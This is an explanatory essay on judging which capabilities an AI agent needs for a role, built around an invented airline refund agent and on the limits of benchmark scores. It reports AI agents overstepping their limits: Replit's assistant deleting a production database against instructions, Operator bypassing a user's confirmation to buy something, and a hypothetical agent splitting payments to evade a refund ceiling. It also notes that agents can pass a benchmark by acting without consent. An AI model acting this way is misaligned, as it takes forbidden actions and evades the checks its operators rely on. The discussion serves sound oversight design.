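# Identifying the critical capabilities of an AI agent for a role, and the validity of general benchmarks

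## Agents, roles and benchmarks

An AI agent is an AI model together with the software, tools and permissions that let it carry out tasks that take several steps. For example, an airline's agent can find a customer's reservation, move it to a later flight and write back with the new departure time, while a chatbot without tools can only explain the rebooking rules. Organisations already use agents for software engineering, research and customer service, and each has had to decide whether an agent was good enough for a particular job.

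To decide well, an organisation needs to know which capabilities are critical for the job, roughly those whose absence would cause more harm than is acceptable in that job, and it needs evidence about whether the agent has them. The easiest figure for a buyer to find is a score on a general benchmark, a public set of test tasks for comparing systems, but a high score may or may not be relevant to what the job requires. The validity of a score for this purpose is the degree to which evidence supports using it to judge whether an agent suits the job.

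### What an organisation deploys

A present-day agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. On its own, the model cannot open a database or send money. The scaffold, the software around the model, gives it tools, memory and instructions and runs its steps. In a typical step, the scaffold passes the model the conversation so far, and the model writes a request, for instance to look up a customer's reservation. The scaffold performs the lookup and adds the result to the conversation, and the model then writes its next request or a reply to the customer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "scaffolding" in much the same sense, for the tools and the code that joins them to the model, while other writers call it a harness. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, notes that anyone who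 evaluates an agent is evaluating the harness and the model together.

Permissions are also part of the package because they determine what a tool can reach. Two agents may run on the same model and code, but one can only read a reservation while the other can also cancel it. In *Terminal Agents*, a survey of agents that work by issuing commands to a computer, Bin, Yuan and colleagues (2026) treat permissions and approval checkpoints as parts of the system's architecture. They attribute an agent's behaviour jointly to the model, the software around it and the environment.

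The scaffold's effect on a model's score varies a good deal. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models on GAIA, a benchmark of general-assistant questions that require web browsing, file reading and multi-step reasoning. Each model was tested in three scaffolds: a plain loop of reasoning and acting, a trio of planner, actor and rater, and a planner that hands its plan to a separate executor. On the harder of two sets of questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 percentage points higher in its best scaffold than in its worst. That figure excludes runs spoiled by a software fault; counting them as failures reduces the gap to 14 points. The gap for GPT-5.5 on the same questions was 6 points. This is one independent researcher's preprint, and the plain loop had different tools from the other two scaffolds, which may account for part of the gap. That hardly matters to a buyer, because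 the tools come with the scaffold. A published score measures a model in a particular scaffold, and the same model may do better or worse in the buyer's own.

Changing one part of an agent can disrupt the others. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 teams that run agents and collected survey answers on 86 systems in production or pilot use. Some teams had fitted their prompts and scaffolds so closely to one model that a newer model could break the workflow, so they had to keep the old model in service alongside the new one.

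### Roles, and an airline's refund agent

A role is the job an organisation gives an agent. It consists of the agent's tasks, users, tools, permissions and limits, and the human checks on its work. A permission is something the software allows the agent to do, while a limit is a rule the agent must follow, whether or not the software enforces it.

AWS's *Establish well-defined agent roles, responsibilities, and success criteria*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends a written job description for every agent. The description should state the agent's purpose, who depends on it, its degree of autonomy, its measures of success, the topics outside its scope and how it passes a case to a human. The guidance offers no data and directs readers to AWS's own products, but it rightly warns against confusing an agent that observes and reports with one that acts by itself. Human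 checks are common. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 68 per cent of the deployed agents ran at most ten steps before a person intervened. The responses date from 2025 and probably over-represent the researchers' professional networks, so the exact share deserves little weight.

Suppose an airline puts an agent on its customer chat to answer questions about flights and fares, change bookings and issue refunds. Its users are passengers. Most are honest, some are angry, and a few want money that the fare rules do not entitle them to. The agent has tools to search the timetable, read reservations, change reservations and issue refunds. The software lets it open only the logged-in customer's reservations, and the refund tool accepts only sums below a ceiling. The software does not enforce the agent's other limits. The agent must apply the fare rules correctly, get the customer's explicit yes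 before changing a booking, and hand over to an employee any request it has no authority to settle.

The role comes in two versions. In the direct version, the agent calls the refund tool and the money leaves the airline's account without an employee reviewing the case first. In the approval version, the same call files a request with the booking, the sum and the agent's stated reason, and an employee approves or rejects it before any money moves. Both versions use the same model and scaffold, and in both the agent answers questions and changes bookings with nobody checking. They differ only in whether the agent can pay refunds without human approval, and this difference alone changes the cost of a mistaken refund.

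### What an agent can do, tends to do and does

A capability is what an agent can do when it tries, as distinct from what it usually does. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) gives a philosophical version of this definition, in which a system has the capability to do something exactly when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". The quotation marks are there to avoid implying too much about the system's inner life. The refund agent has the capability to calculate refunds if, given a reservation and the fare rules, it reliably gets the right amount.

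A propensity is what an agent tends to do. Suppose the airline owes a customer more than the refund tool's ceiling. One agent passes the case to an employee, while another gets around the ceiling by sending two smaller payments. An arithmetic test would not distinguish these agents, because they are equally good at the calculation.

Performance is what the agent does on a given occasion. An agent that can calculate refunds perfectly well may read a long complaint about two trips and refund the wrong one. The failure does not prove that the capability is missing, and one lucky success would not prove that it is there. (How dependably an agent turns capability into performance is a question of its reliability.)

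Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, express the difference between capability and propensity as a difference between two curves. For capability they take over a standard model from educational testing:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the agent's capability, b is the task's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the chance of success rises as θ passes b. When θ equals b the chance is one half, and more capability never lowers it. But an agent can have too much of a propensity as well as too little. For example, a refund agent with no caution pays whoever asks, and one with far too much refers every case to an employee. So for propensities the paper gives each task a lower and an upper bound and multiplies two curves, one that rises past the lower bound and one that falls past the upper, which makes success likely only between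 the bounds.

The researchers predicted the models' results better by using capabilities and propensities together than by using either alone. They had used prompts to raise and lower the propensities, and had written easy multiple-choice questions so that ability would not interfere. Customer chats are much messier, but the result is still a reason to measure both. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) disputes that propensity can be measured by asking the bare model what it would do, because an agent receives different inputs and produces different outputs from a model answering a questionnaire. The paper describes the evidence so far as preliminary.

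### How a general benchmark works

A general benchmark is a fixed, public set of tasks with a scoring rule, designed to compare systems rather than to represent one role. Each task gives the agent a goal and an environment to act in, usually a simulated or sealed-off computer system. When the agent has finished, a grader, often a short program, marks the result as a pass or a fail. The score is the share of tasks passed.

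Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench*, a benchmark of this kind for coding, from real repairs to open-source software. They collected about 90,000 proposed code changes from 12 popular Python projects and kept 2,294 that had resolved a reported problem, came with tests and ran without errors. In each task, the system being tested receives the problem report, which averages 195 words, and the whole codebase from before the repair. It must then change the code to resolve the problem. The grader applies the change and runs the project's tests. At least one of these tests failed before the human repair and passed after it, and a median of 51 others check that existing functions still work. A problem counts as resolved if every test passes, and the score is the percentage of problems resolved.

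*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) states that human engineers removed vague problem reports and overly strict tests to create a later version, SWE-bench Verified. According to Anthropic, scores on that version rose from 40 per cent to over 80 per cent in one year.

Customer service needs a more elaborate environment, since the agent has to deal with a person. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) uses a second language model to play the customer. Its airline tasks come with a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, eleven tools for reading or changing it, a calculator, a tool for transferring the customer to a human, and a written policy. In one task, a customer wants to change a basic economy flight, which the policy forbids, so the agent has to refuse and propose cancelling and rebooking instead. A basic economy customer may cancel only if they booked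 within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, or their travel insurance covers the reason. The cancellation tool does not check these conditions, so if the agent misreads the policy, a forbidden cancellation can go through.

The grader then compares the final database with the one end state that the policy and the customer's wishes allow, and checks that the agent's messages included any information the customer needed, such as a price. The agent scores 1 if both are right and 0 otherwise. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can score 1 improperly, for instance by processing a return without the customer's explicit consent, because the final database is the same either way.

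Averaging removes more detail. The original airline set has 50 tasks, so each failure lowers the score by two percentage points, whether the agent left out a price or wrongly cancelled a trip. Weighting failures equally is sensible for ranking systems, but an airline would hardly treat these two mistakes as equal.

### Why buyers use the scores

Benchmark scores are cheap to obtain because someone else has written the tasks and the grader, and has often paid for the run as well. In 2024, Yao and colleagues put the cost of one pass through τ-bench's retail tasks at around $200, although their figure of 61 cents per task comes to about $70 for the 115 tasks. The scores are also public. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, keeps an open leaderboard and marks an entry as verified when the submission includes the full record of the agent's runs and an independent check has confirmed the result.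 The scores are comparable, at least in principle, because every system faces the same tasks and the same grader. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench*, the announcement of the benchmark's current version, calls τ-bench the "de facto standard" for researchers, model builders and enterprises, though Sierra sells customer-service agents and has an interest in making that claim.

It is harder to tell how much weight buyers give these numbers. In the study by Pan and colleagues, 75 per cent of teams used expert feedback or A/B tests instead of formal benchmarks, and the teams interviewed chose their models by trying the strongest ones they could get. Those teams had engineers and a working product in which to try the models. A buyer with neither has less evidence to choose by. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 deployed agents and found reported capability benchmarks for only 9 and no information on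 third-party testing for 23. Where a benchmark score exists, it may be the only outside evidence such a buyer has.

The invented airline's manager might well start from a leaderboard. Sierra reports that text agents that reason before they answer score about 85 per cent on its customer-service tasks. That score would be the same for the direct and approval versions of the refund role, since no employee in τ-bench approves refunds. Before using it for either version, the manager needs to know what the role depends on and whether the score measures it.

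## How a role determines which failures cause harm

The airline's manager has a leaderboard score of about 85 per cent and two versions of a refund role. The manager can use the score to estimate roughly how often an agent fails on tasks like the benchmark's, but not how much harm those failures would cause, because that depends on what the airline lets the agent do and who is there to stop it.

### Risk as probability times severity

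A failure mode is a particular way of going wrong, such as refunding the wrong person or quoting an out-of-date baggage fee. Its risk is the probability p that it happens in a given case times its severity s, the harm it does when it happens. Adding up the risks of all the failure modes and multiplying by the number of cases n gives the expected loss:

expected loss = n × (p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + …)

Since a benchmark score counts every failure equally, it estimates the probabilities but not the severities, and only for the benchmark's own tasks.

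*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) includes severity in its safety score for agents. The score multiplies the share of tasks in which an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of the breaches, with weights of 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. This is reasonable for comparing models on a shared benchmark, but the worst breach counts only four times as much as the mildest. In an actual role, the worst breach can do far more than four times the harm of the mildest.

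Two agents each handle 1,000 conversations in the direct version of the refund role, where no employee reviews the refunds. All figures in this example are invented. Agent A fails 50 times. In 49 of these failures it makes a small error, such as giving the wrong baggage allowance, that costs the airline $5 to correct. In the other, it refunds $900 to someone who isn't entitled to it. Agent B fails 80 times, and each failure costs the airline $5.

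Agent A: 49 × $5 + 1 × $900 = $1,145

Agent B: 80 × $5 = $400

On a leaderboard, A would score 95 per cent and B 92. The airline should still prefer B, because A's one wrong refund costs more than all of B's failures together. A wrong refund costs 180 times as much as a small error here, so an agent that avoids one can make up to 179 more small errors and still cost the airline less.

### How the role changes probability and severity

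An agent's permissions limit how much harm a failure can cause. If the refund tool accepts at most $1,000, the airline cannot lose more than that on a single call, however badly the agent reasons, though the agent can exceed the limit by splitting a payment across two calls. Where permissions are broad, the airline depends on the agent to follow its instructions.

Rabanser and colleagues recount press reports that in 2025 the AI assistant of Replit, which runs a platform for building software, deleted a production database despite instructions not to. A production database holds the live data on which an application runs. The failure caused harm because the assistant's role gave it permission to alter live data, and the software did not block the command. If the assistant had been working on a copy, recovering from the same failure would have taken roughly as long as making another copy.

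Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) sensibly conclude from such failures, in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, that an organisation should specify an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's but restrict its authority as if the agent were an untrusted account. The organisation then has to turn its written rules into permissions and checks that the agent cannot waive.

The number of conversations an agent handles affects the chance that a rare failure will occur, as well as the total losses from failures. If a failure happens once in 100,000 conversations, a pilot of 1,000 has a 1 per cent chance of including it, while an airline that handles 200,000 a month has an 86 per cent chance of seeing it in the first month. Volume also increases the harm from a single misunderstanding. An employee who misreads a new fare rule gets it wrong at one desk, but an agent may repeat the mistake in every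 conversation to which the rule applies.

The cost of such an error depends on how soon someone notices it. If a misread rule loses $30 in each of 40 conversations a day (invented figures again), the airline loses $1,200 if an employee spots the problem after a day and $16,800 if it goes unnoticed for two weeks. The airline will hear about some errors without looking for them. A passenger whose flight the agent moved to the wrong day will usually complain, but a passenger who received $900 too much has little reason to.

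Customers may also miss an error that they could have looked up. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer inaccurate information about bereavement fares, and a British Columbia tribunal held the airline liable in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case that Pan, Hong and Xie cite. The airline's website stated the rule correctly on another page, but the tribunal held that the customer had reasonably relied on the chatbot and had no duty to double-check its answer. The chatbot caused this loss without moving any money, because it answered customers in the airline's name. Both versions of the refund role share this weakness, since the employee in the approval version sees refund requests but not the agent's answers to questions. An agent that wrongly promises a refund may commit the airline before any request reaches an employee.

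Once someone notices a mistake, the remaining harm depends on how far the mistake can be reversed. The airline can move a passenger back to the original flight if the seat is still free. It can ask for a mistaken $900 refund back, but may not get it. If the airline held each refund for a day before paying it, it could cancel any mistaken ones it found in that time without improving the agent.

An action can also do harm outside the system in which the agent takes it. Futurism retells an account by Sayali Patil, a network consultant, of agents whose job was to fix slow connections. They restarted a server while three other services were handling heavy traffic, which caused a disruption far worse than the slowness. The account is second-hand and names no company, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens. But the mechanism is plausible: the role gave the agents power over a server that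 other services relied on, without a full view of those services. A refund agent can cause a milder form of this harm. When it cancels a booking by mistake, the seat goes back on sale, and another passenger may buy it before anyone finds the error.

### What an employee's approval changes

Suppose the airline uses the approval version of the role instead, and the employee who reviews the requests catches 90 per cent of wrong refunds. Agent A still makes its 49 small errors, which cost $245, but the expected cost of its wrong refund drops from $900 to $90. Agent B made no wrong refunds, so approval does not reduce its expected cost.

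| Agent | Failures per 1,000 conversations | Loss without approval | Expected loss if an employee catches 90% of wrong refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | $1,145 | $335 |
| B | 80 | $400 | $400 |

A is now the better choice, although neither agent has changed. This depends on the employee catching most of the wrong refunds. If the employee catches a share c of them, A's expected loss is $245 + $900 × (1 − c), which is below B's $400 only if c is above about 83 per cent.

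The example leaves out the cost of the review. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 conversations lead to a refund request and that an employee paid $20 an hour spends two minutes on each. The review then costs about $67, slightly more than the $65 that Agent A with approval saves over Agent B. For an airline that already has Agent A, the review is clearly worth paying for, because it avoids an expected $810 of wrong refunds. For an airline that can still choose, Agent B without approval would be slightly cheaper than Agent A with it, so the manager is choosing between combinations of agent and role.

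The example also includes only the airline's losses. A wrongly refused refund costs the airline nothing at first and costs the passenger the full $900. A manager who minimised only the airline's losses might therefore pick an agent that refuses too many refunds. Testing cannot determine whose harm the severity figure should include.

A trial can also miss a rare disaster that would change which agent is the better choice. Suppose that in one conversation in a million, a fraudster can talk Agent B into a long run of refunds worth $1 million in total. This adds $1,000 to B's expected loss per 1,000 conversations, bringing it to $1,400 and making A the better choice even without approval. A trial of 1,000 conversations would miss this failure 999 times out of 1,000.

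Even if a manager knows the probability of a failure, the average loss can be misleading. Multiplying probability by severity makes a one-in-a-million chance of losing $1 million equivalent to a certain loss of $1, but the first is worse for an airline that could not survive losing $1 million. Rabanser and colleagues similarly leave safety out of their overall reliability score, because an agent that behaves safely 99 per cent of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1 per cent could still have a high average. They instead impose a hard constraint against any worsening in safety.

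### Assisting a person and acting alone

If human approval can make up for an agent's errors, an agent that assists a person can be less reliable than one that acts alone, as Rabanser and colleagues argue in general terms. A coding assistant's bad suggestion does no harm until the programmer reviewing it accepts it, whereas a customer-service agent's mistake takes effect immediately if no one reviews its actions. An agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but, in their view, an unacceptable autonomous system.

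Review allows an agent to fail more often without doing more harm, but how much more often depends heavily on the share of errors that reviewers catch. If an error has probability p and severity s, and reviewers catch a share c of errors, the remaining risk is p × (1 − c) × s. With a catch rate of 90 per cent, an agent can fail ten times as often as an unreviewed one and do the same harm. A fall to 80 per cent halves that factor to five, and at 50 per cent it is only two.

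The argument therefore depends on the share of errors that human reviewers catch. Rabanser and colleagues did not measure this share, since they ran their agents on two benchmarks without human reviewers. Their evidence that people catch agents' errors is that coding assistants have spread widely despite imperfect reliability. This shows that programmers find the assistants worth using, but not what share of the errors they catch. Programmers can also run automatic tests on a proposed change, while an employee who approves refunds may have nothing comparable.

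Human review can fail because reviewers get tired, defer to the agent or cannot see the error. Tiredness is a plausible problem in the refund queue. Agent A's reviewer sees 100 requests per 1,000 conversations, of which 99 are correct, so an employee who approved everything without reading it would be right 99 per cent of the time. Improving the agent could make this worse, because the reviewer would see wrong requests even more rarely.

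Deference, or automation bias, is the tendency to trust a machine's output over other information. Pan, Hong and Xie list it among the human conditions that affect the consequences of technical failures. They also cite a report that Deloitte Australia, a consulting firm, prepared for the government. It contained references to works that do not exist and an invented court quotation, apparently produced by AI. The AI was only assisting the firm, but its errors caused harm because the client received the text as the firm's own work and could expect the firm to have checked it. One case cannot show how often reviewers miss such errors, but it does show that involving qualified people does not ensure that anyone checks the output, since anyone who had looked up the references would have found the problem.

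Some errors would get past even a tireless and sceptical reviewer. In the approval version, the employee sees the booking, the sum and the agent's stated reason. If a passenger complains about two trips and the agent picks the wrong one, the employee still sees a real booking, a matching sum and a plausible reason. If one in five wrong refunds looks right like this, the catch rate cannot exceed 80 per cent, which is below the 83 per cent that Agent A needs to beat Agent B. The airline could show the employee the whole conversation and the relevant fare rule, but reading them would take longer than two minutes.

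Review also fails if the agent can get around it. Rabanser and colleagues report that OpenAI's agent Operator made an unauthorised purchase, bypassing the user's confirmation. This was possible because the agent could spend the user's money and the purchase could go through without the user's confirmation. The approval version of the refund role is safer in this respect because the software, not the agent, holds the money until an employee approves the request.

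Regulators sometimes require human review. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) quotes a US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) official as saying that an expert in a drug manufacturer's quality unit must review and clear any output of an AI agent before anyone acts on it. The article suggests that the amount of review could shrink as a company demonstrates that its AI tool is reliable, but notes that without clearer rules, staff who may have to answer for violations have little incentive to review less. The FDA's requirement makes clear who is responsible but does not determine how many errors the reviewer will find.

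Lower reliability is therefore acceptable in an assistant only if reviewers catch most of the serious errors. How many they catch depends on their workload, their expertise and what they can see. An airline that has not measured its reviewers' catch rate has no good reason to assume it is 90 per cent.

### Two established schemes

The FDA's draft guidance *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) sets out a scheme that makes much of this explicit. It is written for companies that use AI models to produce evidence about the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. The guidance is not binding, and Drug Discovery News' *FDA's Action Plan for AI in Drug Development* still listed it as pending finalisation in July 2026.

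Under the draft, a company first writes down the question the model will help answer. It then describes the context of use, meaning the model's exact part in answering the question and any other evidence the company will use. Next, it rates the model's risk from two factors. Model influence is how much the model's output contributes relative to the other evidence. Decision consequence is how significant the bad outcome of a wrong decision would be, and the company should consider both the severity and the probability of the harm. The company rates the two factors independently, and the risk rises with either.

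The remaining four steps are to plan how to establish that the model is credible for this use, carry out the plan, document the results and decide whether the model is adequate. The FDA uses "model risk" to mean the possibility that the output leads to a wrong decision and so to harm, and states that this risk is not intrinsic to the model. The higher the model risk, the stricter the performance criteria should be.

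The draft illustrates the rating with two hypothetical cases. In one, a new drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and earlier trials kept every participant in hospital for 24 hours after the dose. The company wants to use an AI model to predict which participants are at low risk and can go home. The model's prediction alone would determine who goes home, so its influence is high. A participant wrongly sent home might have the reaction without proper treatment, so the consequence of an error is also high. The model risk is therefore high.

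In the other case, an AI system checks how full vials of an injectable drug are. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample of vials from each batch. This makes the model's influence low and brings the risk down to medium.

In the vial example, the model's influence falls because the manufacturer has a separate measurement. Having someone sign off the model's result would not have the same effect. Similarly, an employee who approves a refund after reading only the agent's stated reason adds hardly any evidence, so the agent's influence on the decision stays high. Opening the payment record and checking the fare rules would reduce that influence. It therefore seems better to judge an approval step by the separate evidence it adds than by whether a person is present.

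The FDA also lists options for a company whose evidence for a model is too weak for the model's risk. The company can use other evidence to reduce the model's influence, test the model more rigorously or add development data, introduce controls, or change the modelling approach. If none of this is enough, it has to revise or abandon its use of the model. An airline can likewise look for a better agent, but it can also lower the refund ceiling or move from the direct version to the approval version.

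The FDA is considering a related scheme for medical devices that use generative AI, set out in an August 2026 discussion paper. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes two dimensions of risk, which are the activity of the software, from giving information to acting autonomously, and the consequences of relying on a wrong output. Autonomy corresponds roughly to model influence in the drug guidance. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the paper may also lead to stricter controls on functions that patients use themselves, because patients are less able than clinicians to recognise an error. These are only proposals, and FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* stresses that the paper is neither draft nor final guidance.

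Carmakers use a finer classification from ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Engineers use three scales to rate each hazard that a malfunction could cause, such as unwanted braking on a motorway.

| Class | Severity | Exposure | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
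| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | Medium probability | Difficult or impossible to control |
| 4 | (not used) | High probability | (not used) |

Exposure here is the probability of being in a situation where the malfunction would be dangerous, not the probability of the malfunction itself. Controllability is the ability of the driver or others at risk to avoid the harm.

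The three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, which runs from A, the least demanding, to D. The standard has a lookup table, but adding the class numbers gives the same answer. A sum of 10 means level D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. With a lower sum, or a 0 on any scale, ordinary quality management is enough. A fault that locks the steering at motorway speed would plausibly get the highest class on every scale and so level D. If drivers hardly ever met the dangerous situation (exposure class 1), the same severity and controllability would give only level A.

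The scales need some adapting for an airline, where most of the harm is financial. Exposure would be the share of conversations in which the agent could pay the wrong person. Controllability would be the chance that somebody stops the payment in time. In the standard's guidance, a hazard is normally controllable if at least 90 per cent of drivers could avoid the harm, so the hypothetical employee who catches 90 per cent of wrong refunds would just qualify. This comparison somewhat overstates the employee's ability to prevent harm, because a driver can usually feel the car braking, while a wrong refund may look exactly like a right one.

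Under ISO 26262, engineers assign the level without estimating how often the part will malfunction, which the expected-loss formula requires. The level then determines how rigorously they must design and test the part. An airline can work in the same order. Before testing any agent, it cannot estimate how often one will pay the wrong person, but it can work out what a wrong payment would cost in each version of the role and who could stop it. It can then demand stronger evidence for the direct version.

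## What makes a capability critical

To decide what to look for in an agent, the airline has to connect the harm from a wrong payment to the abilities that would prevent it. A capability is critical for a role if a shortfall in it would cause more harm than the role can tolerate, even with the role's safeguards in place. The same capability can be critical in one role and not in another, because permissions and human checks differ between roles.

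### A test for criticality

To decide whether a capability is critical, the airline supposes that the capability drops to a plausible worse level while the rest of the system stays the same, including the agent's other abilities, its tools and permissions, its users and the human checks. The airline then estimates the harm that would get past the safeguards. The capability is critical if that harm is more than is tolerable in the role.

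One example is the capability of identifying which booking a customer means (all figures are invented). The airline tolerates a loss of $1,000 per 1,000 conversations, 100 of which lead to a refund. The agent currently refunds the wrong booking once in 1,000 refunds, and each mistake costs $900, so the expected loss is $90 per 1,000 conversations. Its other failures, none of which involve refunds, cost another $200. A weaker agent would refund the wrong booking in 2 per cent of refunds, which would raise the expected loss from these mistakes to $1,800. In the approval version, an employee catches 90 per cent of the wrong refunds.

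| Version of the role | Expected loss at the present level | Expected loss at the lower level |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | $290 | $2,000 |
| Approval | $209 | $380 |

Identifying the booking is therefore critical in the direct version but not in the approval version. It would become critical there too if the employee caught fewer than about 56 per cent of the wrong refunds.

The result depends heavily on which worse level is treated as plausible. If the level is zero, nearly every capability is critical, since an agent that cannot read is no use in any customer chat, but if it is only slightly below the present level, none is. A sensible choice is the level of the weakest agent the airline might realistically deploy, or the level its present agent might fall to after a change of model or scaffold. Starace's 28-point gap between scaffolds on the same model suggests that such a fall can be large.

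Lowering one capability at a time can also miss capabilities that compensate for each other. An agent that picks the wrong booking may still notice that the sum does not match what the customer claims to have paid. Either ability could weaken without much harm as long as the other made up for it, so neither would appear critical. But a new model might be worse at both, so the airline should lower the two together.

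### Important, frequent, demanding and distinguishing capabilities

A capability can be central to the work without being critical. Finding a good replacement flight is a large part of a rebooking agent's job, but the customer sees the proposed flight before agreeing to it and can ask for another. An agent that often proposed poor flights would mostly waste people's time. Recognising that a customer is describing a medical emergency, by contrast, isn't part of refund work, but an agent that replied by asking for the booking reference could do serious harm.

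Ratings of importance cannot identify the critical capabilities by themselves. In *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) had workers weigh the capabilities their tasks require. They note that these weights are relative and do not show whether an agent meets a required level. Relative weights would add up to the same total whether a role had ten critical capabilities or none.

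Frequency of use is also a poor guide to whether a capability is critical. The refund agent uses its skill at polite phrasing in every reply, but the airline would lose very little if the agent's prose became clumsy. The same workers reported the hours they spent on each activity separately from its importance, which is sensible because people can spend most of the week on things that hardly matter.

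A critical capability can also be easy. Most people can copy a six-character booking reference correctly, but a mistake can send $900 to a stranger. Prunty and colleagues rate the demands of test questions from 0 to 5, and a critical capability may well be at level 1, which is roughly a demand that most adults would meet. Calming a furious passenger takes more skill than most adults have, but if the agent fails, the passenger asks for an employee and the airline pays for only a few minutes of that employee's time.

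A capability can be critical even if it does not distinguish between agents, though buyers comparing agents naturally look at how they differ. If every agent on the shortlist copies booking references perfectly, this capability does not help the airline choose between them, but it is still critical, and the airline has to check it whenever the model changes. The agents may also differ widely in how many languages they speak, which is irrelevant to an airline whose customers all write in English. General benchmarks tend to favor capabilities that distinguish systems, because a task that every system passes cannot rank them.

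### The other meaning of "critical"

AI developers use "critical" in nearly the opposite sense. In their safety frameworks, which are their policies for managing the most severe risks from their models, a critical capability is one that makes a model dangerous to the public.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) defines Critical Capability Levels as levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigations. They cover help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and the automation of AI research. This version adds Tracked Capability Levels for significant risks that may appear at lower capability levels.

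OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds. A High capability significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, while a Critical one creates a meaningful risk of an unprecedented kind of threat. Severe harm means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model with a High capability needs safeguards before release, and one with a Critical capability also needs them during development. These definitions may soon change, since OpenAI is rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

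Developers worry that a model has too much of a capability, while an organisation filling a role worries that its agent has too little. Developers also set their levels by what a model could do without safeguards, whereas an organisation tests an agent for a role with the safeguards in place. A manager therefore can't tell from a "Critical" rating in cybersecurity whether a model can find the right booking.

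A capability can be critical in both senses at once. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, designated GPT-6 Astra the company's first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, also rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers for this work. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI's researchers had used it to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classed as high severity. If a software company relied on such an agent alone to check its product, attackers could exploit any flaws the agent missed, so the ability to find flaws would be critical to the role for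 the same reason that it is dangerous in the wrong hands.

The two ideas also share a method. Google DeepMind starts from the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and works back to the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to cause it. An airline can likewise start from a wrong refund and work back to the capabilities its agent would have needed to prevent it.

### Hard cases for the definition

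Some capabilities matter only about once a year. Suppose an airport closes for a day, and special rules determine which passengers get a refund and which get only a new flight. A direct-version agent that misapplies these rules pays $300 each to 1,000 passengers who are not entitled to it. For an airline with 2.4 million conversations a year, this $300,000 loss adds $125 per 1,000 conversations to the present $290. The total of $415 is well below the $1,000 the airline tolerates, so the capability is not critical on the average alone. But the airline may be unwilling to lose $300,000 in a day. It should therefore set limits on both its average loss and its loss from any single event. A capability is critical if a shortfall would breach either limit.

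If the refund tool calculates the amount from the fare rules, the model's own arithmetic can get much worse without causing harm. The model still has to pass the tool the right booking and notice when the tool returns an error. Since an agent includes its tools, calculating refunds is still one of the agent's capabilities and may still be critical, but the airline now has to test the tool. A plausible worse level for the tool might be a fare table that is a week out of date.

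Lists of capabilities sometimes obscure the difference between ability and permission. GovTech's *Capabilities*, a catalogue from Singapore's government technology agency, includes reasoning and planning alongside business transactions such as processing refunds. But an agent's power to pay refunds comes largely from permission. If the airline withdrew that permission, customers would have to wait for an employee, and the agent would stop paying wrong refunds. The critical capability is paying the right refund, which is critical only because the airline lets the agent pay refunds.

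The capabilities easiest to overlook are those that every human applicant has. Prunty and colleagues observe that employers look for the skills and attributes that set candidates apart and assume that all candidates share the same basic mental abilities. That assumption is reasonable for adult humans but not for AI systems, which can know far more facts than any person and still be unreliable at something elementary. The researchers also criticise the skills list in O\*NET, the standard American catalogue of occupations, for emphasising professional attributes over the abilities that all adults have.

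A language model has no clock, so unless the scaffold supplies the date and time, an agent cannot reliably apply a rule like the one in τ-bench that allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking. The definition correctly counts knowing the date and time as critical, since a shortfall would cause harm whether or not anyone had listed the capability. But people can apply the test only to capabilities they have thought of, and a manager who starts from the old job description will probably leave this one out, because no airline would list it in a job advertisement.

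### What the agent tends to do

An agent may also have a capability and not use it. Suppose the refund agent can read the payment record but, late in a long conversation, tends to rely on what the customer told it instead. The agent would pass a test of whether it can read the record. The harm comes from a propensity, so a role needs requirements for propensities as well as capabilities.

The same test works for these requirements, but the airline has to consider a change in both directions. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues' model implies that an agent can have too much or too little of a propensity. An agent with too little persistence gives up at the first error message and leaves customers without their refunds, while an agent with too much may treat the refund ceiling as another obstacle and send two smaller payments to get around it.

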